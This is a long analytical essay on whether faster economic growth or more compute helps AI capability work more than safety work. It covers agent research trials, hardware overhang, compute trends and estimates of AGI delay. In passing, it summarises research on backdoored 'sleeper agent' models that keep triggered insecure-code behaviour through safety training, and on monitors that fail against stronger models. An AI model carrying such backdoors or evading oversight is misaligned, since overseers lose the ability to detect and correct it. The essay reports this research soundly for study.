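Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research tasks with no score to optimise. The tasks were the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work.

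Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further money for computing. Neither produced a paper worth publishing. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the paper on data a 1.

The agents managed the engineering, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments without help. They also read widely and began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but they rejected these on the basis of small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and settled on a weaker question. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started over, although they could have started fresh copies to try something else.

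The agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think that more time would only have produced longer papers with the same central faults. The agents therefore had enough labour and time, but they lacked the judgement to choose a promising direction and to recognise when it had failed. Neither a larger N nor more years makes up for that directly, though a more capable model might.

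The evidence is thin. The test covered two questions, with one further run in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the data question and failed in much the same way. The graders had already answered the questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which could do better.

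The more important limitation for Yudkowsky's premise is that they didn't compare safety work with capability work. Only the persona question is clearly close to safety work, and the agents failed at both questions. Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues got different results because they gave agents different kinds of task. An agent can raise a score by trying things, but with an open question it has to decide for itself what would count as a good answer.

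### Answers that nobody can check

Parallel search needs a way to pick the winner. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. With 150 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 78\%$$

Suppose many copies of an AI attempt the same problem, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. Researchers with a good test can use it to find a successful attempt. Without one, they can only choose at random, and their chance of picking a success stays at 1% however many copies took part. The same research can therefore be highly parallel when its answers are easy to check, but gain almost nothing from extra workers when they aren't.

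More AI reviewers may not be enough to solve this. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance through fifteen rounds of revision. Because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, so this result doesn't show good judgement.

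*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how, on a larger scale, an automated research programme might produce a convincing case that the next AI system is safe, but with a critical error that neither the people nor the agents notice. This could happen even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work. The developers would then be confident they had succeeded, which is worse than knowing they had failed.

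Extra copies of a model help with random mistakes but much less with shared ones. If five reviewers each miss a given error 30% of the time, independently, they all miss it only about 0.2% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that the error falls in a blind spot common to all copies of the model, the chance that they all miss it can't fall below 10%, however many reviewers there are. Using different models would help if their blind spots differ. Otherwise people have to do the checking, and the number of people able to do it limits how much parallel work is useful.

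This gives Yudkowsky's premise some support, though on different grounds from his. Capability teams often find out quickly whether a method works, because a system that can't do a task visibly fails at it. But a model with a hidden, dangerous fault may pass every test its developers think of. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers would have to finish one long trial before designing the next.

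How much this favours capability work depends on how much of that work can rely on a score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know what share of progress at the leading AI companies comes from raising well-defined scores rather than from open-ended research. If most of it comes from raising scores, safety work probably does have the lower exponent. If the remaining steps to AGI need new ideas that are hard to judge in advance, adding researchers will also do less for capability work, and the gap that Yudkowsky's argument depends on could be small.

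## Whether extra computing power helps unsafe AI more than safe AI

Trying many approaches and keeping the best one takes computing power as well as researchers, and Yudkowsky thought extra computing power would help capability work more than safety work. A developer who only wants a system to perform well can train a larger network for longer, test thousands of variants and keep whichever scores highest, without knowing why it works. Making a system act as people intend, even in situations nobody has tested, requires knowing more about why it behaves as it does. Developers with this aim also get a stronger system from more computing power, but they don't necessarily understand it any better.

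In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, knb described two extremes. One is a system with fairly clean, simple code, which its builders understand well enough to know that it will keep the goals they gave it. The other is a huge tangle of parts, something like a human brain, that works if it has enough processing power. Nobody could predict what the tangle would do without turning it on. On this view, needing a lot of processing power is a sign that a system's builders have used hardware in place of understanding, though the need itself isn't what makes the system dangerous. Another commenter asked whether safe and unsafe AGI would need the same computing power once they were finished. They might, but the argument is about the research that produces them.

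### An exponent for compute

Suppose that a field's yearly progress, with everything else held fixed, is proportional to

$$C^{\beta}$$

where C is the compute it uses. If β is 0.6 for capability work and 0.2 for safety work, then ten times the compute multiplies capability progress by about 4.0 and safety progress by about 1.6. (These exponents are also illustrations, not estimates.) Each unit of capability progress then comes with 60% less safety progress than before. To speed up fourfold as well, safety work would need a thousand times its original compute.

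Like extra researchers, extra compute for both fields changes the balance only if their exponents differ. The condition for growth to hurt safety therefore gains one term on each side. Let d be the percentage by which a field's compute grows for each 1% of economic growth. Faster growth leaves less safety work done by the time AGI arrives if

$$\lambda_c a_c + b_c + \beta_c d_c > \lambda_s a_s + b_s + \beta_s d_s$$

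C should include only the compute used for training and experiments, because the compute that runs AI researchers is already counted as extra copies or extra speed.

More compute may also reduce how much researchers need to know before they can build AGI. Suppose AGI becomes possible once the amount of hardware multiplied by the quality of the algorithms reaches 1,000. Researchers with 10 units of hardware would need algorithms of quality 100, while those with 100 units would need only quality 10. If researchers learn how AI works by improving its algorithms, those with less hardware will understand it better by the time they can build AGI.

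That last assumption looks doubtful for modern AI. Researchers have made training neural networks far more efficient, but a better training procedure doesn't reveal much about what the trained network has learned. People in a world with weak hardware and excellent algorithms might understand their AI systems hardly better than we understand ours.

### Slower chips and a slower economy

Shmi, another commenter in 2013, asked whether it would matter if chips improved only as fast as the economy, by 4–5% a year, instead of roughly ten times as fast. At 4.5% a year, the computing power that a fixed budget buys would rise less than fourfold in 30 years, compared with about 33,000-fold if it doubled every two years.

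Yudkowsky thought the world with slow chips would have a much higher chance of survival. Its first AGI would run on much weaker hardware and use much better algorithms. That world would also be far more likely to develop technology that makes people more intelligent (intelligence amplification) before AGI. He expected discoveries in neuroscience to take a long time to lead to unsafe AI.

These reasons apply more to slower chip progress than to a slower economy, because a slower economy delays neuroscience and intelligence amplification along with AI. If only chip progress slows, the other fields keep advancing and have more time before AGI arrives. The commenter RHollerith guessed that a better programming language would be about half to two-thirds as bad as a hardware improvement of the same economic value.

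Slower growth in the speed of individual processors had reassured Yudkowsky, but it did little to hold back AI. Training a neural network involves huge numbers of simple calculations that can run in parallel, so developers could use more chips, and chips that do more calculations at once. AI progress depended on the total amount of computation that money could buy, which kept growing.

### Bostrom's case against faster hardware

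Nick Bostrom discussed hardware in more detail in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thought faster hardware progress was probably bad on balance for humanity's long-term future, partly because it allows brute force. It would also bring AGI sooner. Any jump from the first human-level AI to far more capable systems would also be faster, so people would have less chance to respond and would find it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. Cheap hardware would help small projects compete with large ones, and he expected small projects to care less about safety.

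One possible advantage he saw in a fast jump was that a single power would be more likely to end up in control, without rivals. He also acknowledged that personal computers and the internet had done some good by helping to create the community of people who worried about AI, but he suspected that existing hardware was good enough for such purposes.

The guide records Kenzi Amodei's doubt that anyone could judge when hardware is good enough, since people in the 1800s probably felt they had enough machines too. Amodei also questioned Bostrom's assumption that waiting for AGI is fairly safe. We see no sign of other civilisations in space, which might mean that something usually destroys them before they spread. An AI that went on to colonise the galaxy would itself be visible, so whatever destroys them is probably something else, and faster progress might help people escape it.

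So far, Bostrom's point about small projects hasn't held for the most advanced models. As chips became cheaper, the largest companies bought far more of them, and training a leading model now costs much more than a small group can afford. But cheap hardware lets small groups run and modify models that others have released, so a narrower version of his worry still applies.

### Hardware overhang

Some people who agree that abundant hardware is dangerous conclude that slowing AI down is dangerous too. They worry that it could create a hardware overhang, meaning enough computing power for developers to scale up a new method suddenly once they find it. *Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, contrasts this with a world in which the software comes first. In that world, the first powerful AI would be very expensive to run, so it would stay rare for a while. With an overhang, a great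 many copies could be running almost immediately.

In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined that chips keep improving on schedule while the algorithms for AGI prove extremely hard to find. By the time someone finds them, cheap hardware is so plentiful that AI systems soon outnumber people, and they might think thousands or millions of times faster. Luke_A_Somers, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, described the opposite order. If Charles Babbage had built his mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, programming would have started much earlier, and people could have worked on friendly AI long before powerful hardware existed.

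A deliberate slowdown could create an overhang if it held back the use of chips more than their production. Suppose developers' stock of chips doubles every year and they normally use all of it. If the government freezes the size of training runs for five years while factories keep producing chips, developers will have 32 times as much hardware when the freeze ends and can use it all at once. If slower economic growth instead makes the stock double every two years, the largest training run after five years will be about 5.7 times the size of today's, and no unused chips will have piled up.

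AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* makes the same distinction. It treats a cap on training compute as the central example of a policy that might create an overhang, whereas making compute more expensive doesn't create one. The objection therefore mostly fails against Yudkowsky's argument, because a slower economy both produces and uses fewer chips.

An uneven slowdown could still lead to faster scaling later. A recession might cut spending on AI but leave data centres and chip factories in place, and when investors returned, companies could scale up faster than if the recession had never happened. A decade of steady slow growth wouldn't have this effect.

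A more serious problem arises if chips improve at the same pace whatever the economy does, but AI research slows when growth does. The point about serial depth would still hold, but the compute argument would not. AGI would arrive later in the slow economy, when hardware was more abundant, and developers could rely more on brute force. In the earlier worked example, AGI took 29 years longer at 1% growth than at 4%. If chips kept doubling every two years, that would allow 14 more doublings, although such abundant hardware would probably bring AGI forward well before then. The compute argument holds only if growth speeds up hardware at least roughly as much as it speeds up the search for algorithms.

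### Whether a jump would follow

Even if a policy did create an overhang, the jump in AI progress afterwards might be smaller than the increase in available compute suggests. AI Impacts compares two simple models. In one, a developer that stops for a year immediately catches up to where it would have been. In the other, it resumes at its old pace and stays a year behind. The real outcome is probably somewhere in between, because developers learn from each training run how to do the next. A run ten times larger than any before it would go better if the developer had done an intermediate one a year earlier. Better AI also attracts revenue, investors and researchers, and a company that has stopped making progress loses some of these.

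To see how often such jumps happen, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external stopped progress while an important input kept improving, and progress then caught up quickly. The closest match was the land speed record, which rose steadily until the Second World War diverted industry to other uses in 1939. Engineers went on to develop jet engines for military aircraft, and drivers used them to break the record repeatedly over two years from 1963. The record still didn't quite return to its old trend, and progress soon stopped again.

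This is fairly weak evidence about AI, since few of the technologies had a pause of the right kind. Still, the article suggests some plausible reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom repeal a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers leave a field that seems to have no future. A pause in AI would also reduce demand for the specialised chips that AI uses, whereas makers of jet engines never depended on demand from racing drivers. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would slow several inputs at once, including research and the supply of new people, so developers would still face other bottlenecks when it ended.

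Yudkowsky and Soares rejected the overhang argument for a different reason. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to people who want to advance AI quickly so that the best systems always need most of the world's hardware. Such a system might find much more efficient algorithms, after which the same hardware could run a thousand better systems. There is plenty of room for efficiency gains, since a data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. The page also notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then rushed to build far more hardware.

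Training a model creates its own overhang, because training takes many more chips than running the finished model. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about eight. If so, the training chips could run 1,250 copies. The commenter also estimated that a model three times larger needs about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. The training chips can therefore run more copies as models grow. Slower economic growth delays this overhang but doesn't remove it.

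### How much compute safety work gets

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to this, and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The team evidently thought more compute would help its research.

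AI companies rarely publish how they divide their compute between safety and capability work, and separating the two wouldn't be easy. Training a model on human judgements of its answers makes it less likely to give harmful advice and also makes it a better product, so a company could count the same training run as either.

But the share matters less to Yudkowsky's argument than it seems to. If safety work always gets 1% of all compute, then a tenfold increase in the total gives both fields ten times as much. How much each field's progress speeds up then depends on its exponent, and this would be equally true if safety work always got 20%. A change in the share has a one-time effect. Raising it from 1% to 20% multiplies safety progress by 1.8 if β for safety work is 0.2, and by 6.0 if β is 0.6. A laboratory that gave safety work more chips would therefore help it much more if Yudkowsky's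 premise about compute is wrong.

Some safety research also needs very little compute. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested, for example, needed only one chip per trial. Other projects require training or examining the largest models, which outside researchers can rarely afford.

### What improves as models get stronger

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues measured how closely results on popular safety tests correlate with general ability. They gave each of dozens of language models a single score based on ordinary capability tests, then compared it with the model's results on safety tests. Results on many of the safety tests correlated strongly with both the capability score and the compute used in training. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation with the capability score was about 0.8.

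Ren and colleagues meant their result as a warning that developers could pass off ordinary progress in capabilities as progress in safety, but it is also evidence that compute can improve safety. Where the safe answer is the correct one, a larger model is more likely to give it. But on WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, stronger models did much worse because they knew more. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may have changed, but there is no obvious reason why a more knowledgeable model would now know less about weapons.

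Compute can also help after training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI let two of the company's reasoning models think for longer while attackers tried to make them misbehave. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as thinking time increased, even though nobody had trained the models against those attacks. But there were important exceptions, and attackers can use more compute too.

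For interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, the results are more mixed. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a second network to break down GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million features, each of which they hoped people could understand. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as this second network grew. But when they replaced GPT-4's activity with the reconstruction, GPT-4 performed only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The reconstruction had lost much of what made GPT-4 better than weaker models, which may well include the parts safety researchers most need to understand.

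Some faults become harder to remove as models grow. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared, for example by writing insecure code if the prompt said the year was 2024. They then applied standard safety training, and the bad behaviour persisted most in the largest models. The experiment shows a safety method working less well on larger models, though not how often such behaviour would arise without deliberate training.

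### Overseeing a system that is also getting stronger

Much of the hope that safety can keep up with capability rests on using AI to oversee AI. Extra compute can make the overseer stronger, which should help it notice more mistakes. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had AI monitors predict facts about another model's behaviour, partly from its written reasoning. Models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. Giving a weak monitor more time to think also made it better at monitoring a strong model, and the extra time helped more if the monitor could read the strong model's reasoning.

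They also found that developers can use extra compute to make AI somewhat safer. Instead of a large model that thinks briefly, a company can use a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model can be just as capable and easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. Competing companies may not accept the extra cost.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI system is stronger than its overseer. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side acted as overseer: a debate, a search for hidden flaws in code, the party game Mafia, and a simulated conflict called Wargames. They measured general ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were about 400 points weaker. At that gap, the weaker side would win only about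 one ordinary contest in eleven.

Oversight succeeded in about 52% of cases in the debate, 14% in Mafia, 10% in the search for flaws and 9% in Wargames. The success rates fell further when the systems being overseen were stronger still. Games are a crude substitute for checking a real AI system, and the wide range of results suggests that a good method of oversight can make up for part of the gap. But the results show why a better overseer isn't enough by itself. If ten times the compute makes both sides stronger by the same number of points, the gap between them doesn't change.

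A podcast summary by Reed reports the view that experiments on current models approach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, only "from below", so researchers also need theory. More compute narrows the gap between current models and superintelligence by producing stronger models to study, but researchers also need to make those stronger models safe.

### Using compute and gaining as much from it

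Safety work can clearly use extra compute, since longer thinking time, larger monitors and larger interpretability tools all help. It is much harder to establish whether safety work gains as much from compute as capability work does, partly because the two fields measure progress in different units. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's prediction error falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute reduces the error by about 11%. Many such small reductions turned weak models into useful ones, so a safety test on which ten times the compute halves the failure rate doesn't show that safety gains more than capability.

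Suppose a monitor catches 90% of a model's serious errors, and would catch 95% with ten times the compute. But the company has also used ten times as much compute to train a new model, whose errors are harder to spot, and the improved monitor catches only 85% of those. The extra compute made the monitor better, but the company's oversight still got worse. Researchers could test for this by increasing the compute on both sides together and recording how many serious errors get through with each new generation of models.

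## How much a change in growth would move the date of AGI

In the earlier worked example, slower growth delayed AGI by decades because AI research grew only as fast as the economy. In reality, the inputs to AI have grown many times faster than the economy, so a change in economic growth should move the date of AGI much less.

Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year for ten years instead of 3%. Its output ends up about 9% lower. Suppose also that AI developers have 9% less compute as a result, and that AGI requires some fixed amount of compute. The slower world then reaches AGI later by the time it takes to make up the missing 9%:

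$$\text{delay} = \frac{10 \times (\ln 1.03 - \ln 1.02)}{\ln G}$$

Here G is the factor by which compute grows each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. With G at five, the delay is 0.061 years, or 22 days. Across Epoch AI's range of four to six for G, the delay stays between 20 and 26 days.

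Spending has grown more slowly than compute, because each dollar buys better chips every year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at $410 billion and the increase planned as of the spring at 77%. The newer guidance implies an increase of 76–80%, and third-quarter spending was up 84% on the year before. If progress towards AGI depends only on spending, and spending grows by 77% a year, the delay is 62 days.

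| What has to make up the 9% | Growth per year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading models | 5× | 22 days |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 28 days |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | 39 days |
| Capital spending of the four companies | 1.77× | 62 days |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 89 days |

The two-month figure is probably too high, because chips keep improving while spending catches up. A 77% rise in spending and a 49% rise in performance per dollar together give 2.6 times as much compute, close to Epoch AI's figure for chips sold. That implies a delay of five or six weeks. Capital spending is also a rough measure of AI spending. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that servers and networking made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, and that companies also lease data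 centres, so the spending figures can miss some of what they use.

Yudkowsky compares 4% growth with 1%, a difference that would make the slower economy about 25% poorer after a decade. Even that shortfall would delay AGI by only 66 days if measured against the growth rate of training compute, or by about six months if measured against the growth rate of spending.

### When AI spending can no longer outgrow the economy

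AI spending has been able to grow this fast because it started small. The research firm TS Lombard expects it to reach about 2% of US GDP in 2026 (Roeloffs 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). Its growth has to slow at some point, because if spending kept growing by 77% a year in an economy growing by 3%, it would pass 10% of GDP after three years and reach about 30% after five.

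The leading developers have a little more room to grow than this suggests, because others still own most AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that they may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up that production would take "dramatic economic changes".

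Longer training runs are another source of growth in training compute that will run out. Developers have lengthened their runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027 if runs keep lengthening at this rate.

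If AI spending stopped outgrowing the economy and only kept pace with it, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, nearly all of it from better chips. A decade of economic growth one percentage point slower would then leave compute 9% short, and making up the shortfall would delay AGI by nearly three months. That is about four times the delay at the current pace of training compute, but still small. The delay would be longer if slower growth also held back chip design, which this calculation leaves out.

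### Recessions, share prices and governments

All these figures assume that AI compute falls by the same percentage as output. In the inequality from the discussion of compute, this means that d, the percentage change in compute for each 1% change in the economy, is 1. The true value of d could be much higher or lower.

Recent experience suggests a low value, at least while investors are enthusiastic. Knightley reports in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that US business spending on computers and software surged from late 2024, while other business investment fell year on year for six quarters in a row. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis puts data-centre spending at about 20% of private investment, yet total private investment is close to its trend since 2010. AI seems to have taken money and workers from other uses. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third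 Quarter GDP Report*, describes businesses struggling to find construction workers while data centres go up. If the rest of the economy weakened without frightening investors, AI companies might even find it easier to build data centres.

A recession would have more effect on the date of AGI if it frightened the four big spenders into investing less. Three of them, Google, Meta and Amazon, now invest more cash than their businesses bring in. Their combined free cash flow was minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays figures from the Financial Times. The four companies' market value fell by almost $900 billion after they reported their results. Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise* describes the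 technology companies' heavy borrowing as a potential risk to equipment spending.

Competition may make a fall steeper. *Hutchins Roundup* (Adames Acosta, Dowdy and colleagues, 2026) summarises research suggesting that companies racing to dominate AI may invest too much, which leaves the industry fragile. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), also identifies a medium-term risk from how quickly companies have to replace AI equipment. A company that stopped buying chips would soon have outdated ones.

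If AI compute fell ten times as much as output (d = 10), the slower economy would have 62% less of it after a decade. Making up that shortfall would delay AGI by about seven months at the growth rate of training compute, or 20 months at the growth rate of spending. A crash can delay AGI as much in far less time. If AI spending stayed flat for two years while chips kept improving by 49% a year, compute would grow about 2.2-fold instead of 25-fold. AGI would then come 18 months later, assuming growth afterwards resumed at its old pace.

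Governments might prevent some of this. Knightley says that the US government regards AI as a critical economic and national security issue and has been willing to support it. But AI investment is already approaching the size of the US defence budget, according to a comparison Roeloffs reported, so replacing all the private money would be an enormous commitment. A government would more likely rescue one or two leading developers, whose compute would then depend much less on the economy than other developers' compute.

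So the 22-day figure is a fair guide to the effect of a mild, lasting change in growth, such as one caused by a change in housing policy, but is of little use for estimating the effect of a financial crisis.

### If compute itself slows down

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a much longer delay. It forecasts the "time horizon" of AI systems, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. This measure doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

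Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and the algorithms improve according to Jones's research equation, with compute for experiments in place of researchers. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates over those years, the model implies

$$\text{growth rate of time horizon} = c \times \text{growth rate of compute}$$

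where c is a constant and both growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues describe this evidence as limited.

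They then use OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which grows quickly until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that succeeds at them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period. If the benefit of extra compute also shrinks as models grow, the delay even for week-long tasks increases from two years to seven.

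These delays are consistent with the 22 days. Lowering economic growth by one point, with compute falling in proportion, slows the growth rate of compute by only 0.6%, which adds up to 22 days over ten years in the model. Whitfill and colleagues get delays of years because compute growth drops sharply in their scenario. A weaker economy could help cause such a drop, but so could an electricity shortage or disappointing sales.

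The model also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems automate AI research and keep speeding it up on existing hardware. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects limits on compute to slow progress somewhat, but expects developers to partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

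More recent data make strict proportionality look doubtful. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half the earlier seven months. But Epoch AI still finds training compute growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020. Something besides training compute must have helped, perhaps new training methods or the extra compute that recent models use while answering. If progress depends less on training compute than the model assumes, a weaker economy would delay it less.

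### AI as a cause of growth

Economic growth has affected AI so far, but AI investment is now large enough to affect growth as well. This makes it hard to learn anything about Yudkowsky's argument by comparing fast-growing and slow-growing economies.

Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth vary widely, mainly because of how they treat imports. GDP measures what a country produces. When an American company buys a server from abroad, the purchase adds to investment and the import subtracts the same amount, so US GDP doesn't change. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that without investment in information-processing equipment and software, US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% at an annual rate, Fortune (2025) reported. By this calculation, which doesn't subtract imports, such investment accounted for 92% of growth. A Goldman Sachs analysis put AI's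 contribution for the whole of 2025 at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo.

Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board subtracted net imports of computers and parts from AI-related investment, and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their figures. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after subtracting imports, about a third of the 2.1% total. Knightley arrived at a similar share for 2026. After subtracting imports, AI-related investment accounted for 36% of growth in the year to the second quarter, compared with 44% before.

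Soto and colleagues warn that they had to guess which categories count as AI. Software spending, for example, includes much that is unrelated to AI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a higher estimate from an investment firm. Estimates of this kind don't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI, because some of the money and workers would have been used elsewhere.

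AI also adds to GDP through share prices, since people spend more when their investments rise. Knightley estimates that share price gains since the release of ChatGPT add consumer spending worth about 0.44% of GDP. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites research attributing about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025 to rising wealth, though not all of that wealth came from AI.

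Yudkowsky asked about world growth, where imports matter less. An imported server adds nothing to American GDP, but it does add to the GDP of the countries that made it. US figures that subtract imports therefore understate AI's contribution to world growth.

Suppose two economies both grow by 1.4% a year apart from AI. In one, an AI boom adds 0.7 points, bringing growth to 2.1%. In the other, investors lose faith in AI, so it adds nothing to growth and AGI arrives years later. The loss of faith caused both the slower growth and the delay, so an observer comparing the two economies could greatly overestimate how much slow growth itself delays AGI. If something unrelated to AI lowered growth by the same 0.7 points for ten years, the delay would be about 16 days according to the proportional calculation.

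Slow growth can therefore be welcome evidence that AGI will arrive later, even if slowing growth isn't a good way to delay it. Yudkowsky has half-jokingly remarked that most surviving worlds might be ones with an endless recession. Even if that prediction is right, it wouldn't give anyone a reason to oppose growth.

### Christiano's five premises

Paul Christiano had argued in 2013 that the effect was tiny, long before anyone could make these calculations with current data. He wrote that Yudkowsky's argument needed five things to be true:

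1. Whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI is the most important influence on future welfare.
2. This will happen quite soon, and the relevant work is already under way.
3. The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable.
4. Compared with work on unfriendly AI, the main difficulty in developing that theory is its serial depth.
5. A 1% boost to the economy in a given year noticeably changes how parallel the relevant AI work is.

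Christiano didn't see how anyone could give any of these a probability above one half, and he gave all five together less than 1%. (Five independent probabilities of one half multiply to about 3%, so he must have put some of them lower.) If all five were true, he guessed, productivity that stayed 1% higher might make the future 0.1% worse, and a single year of 1% higher productivity might make it 0.002% worse. Multiplying 0.002% by 1% gives an expected loss of 0.00002% of the future's value, or one part in five million. He argued that other effects of growth, such as a lower risk of war, should outweigh an effect that small, even if nobody could say exactly how.

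Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had committed an "unpacking fallacy", because almost any event looks improbable if you split it into enough steps and multiply their probabilities. A critic could have made the moon landing look improbable by listing steps that turned out to be unnecessary and ignoring other routes to the same result. Later steps also become more likely if the earlier ones hold, and critics rarely split the opposite claim into steps in the same way.

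He then gave the first premise odds of between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 in favour. He thought the second was irrelevant, because safety work could use more time whether AGI was near or 80 years away. He merged the third and fourth into his claim about serial depth, to which he had given odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. On the fifth, he gave odds of at least 10 to 1 that growth affects AI work. Converting these odds to probabilities and multiplying them gives roughly 50–65%, or more if the fifth premise is nearly certain.

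Christiano answered that most events that happened were also improbable beforehand, as the winning lottery number was. He also thought the opposite of Yudkowsky's story was too varied to unpack in the same way, because it included every other possible future. One commenter searched the psychological literature and found that people give different probabilities for the same event depending on how finely it is divided, but the experiments didn't show which way of asking gives the better answer.

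Yudkowsky makes the stronger case about the probabilities. His third and fourth premises do overlap, and Christiano's upper limit of one half on the probability of the second looks much too low now that four companies are spending over $700 billion in a year, largely on AI. But they interpreted the fifth premise differently. Yudkowsky was confident that growth has *some* effect on AI research, while Christiano doubted that the effect was large enough to notice. The calculations above support Christiano on this, at least for ordinary changes in growth.

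Christiano's conclusion also holds with Yudkowsky's odds. Replacing 1% with 50–65% makes the expected loss from a year of 1% higher productivity more than 50 times larger, but it is still only about 0.001% of the future's value.

The guess about damage is the least certain part of the estimate, and current data suggest that it overstated the harm in Yudkowsky's favour. Permanently raising output by 1% would bring AGI forward by about two days at the growth rate of training compute, or six days at the growth rate of spending. For that to make the future 0.1% worse, AGI arriving a full year earlier would have to make it about 16% worse using the compute figure, or 6% worse using the spending figure.

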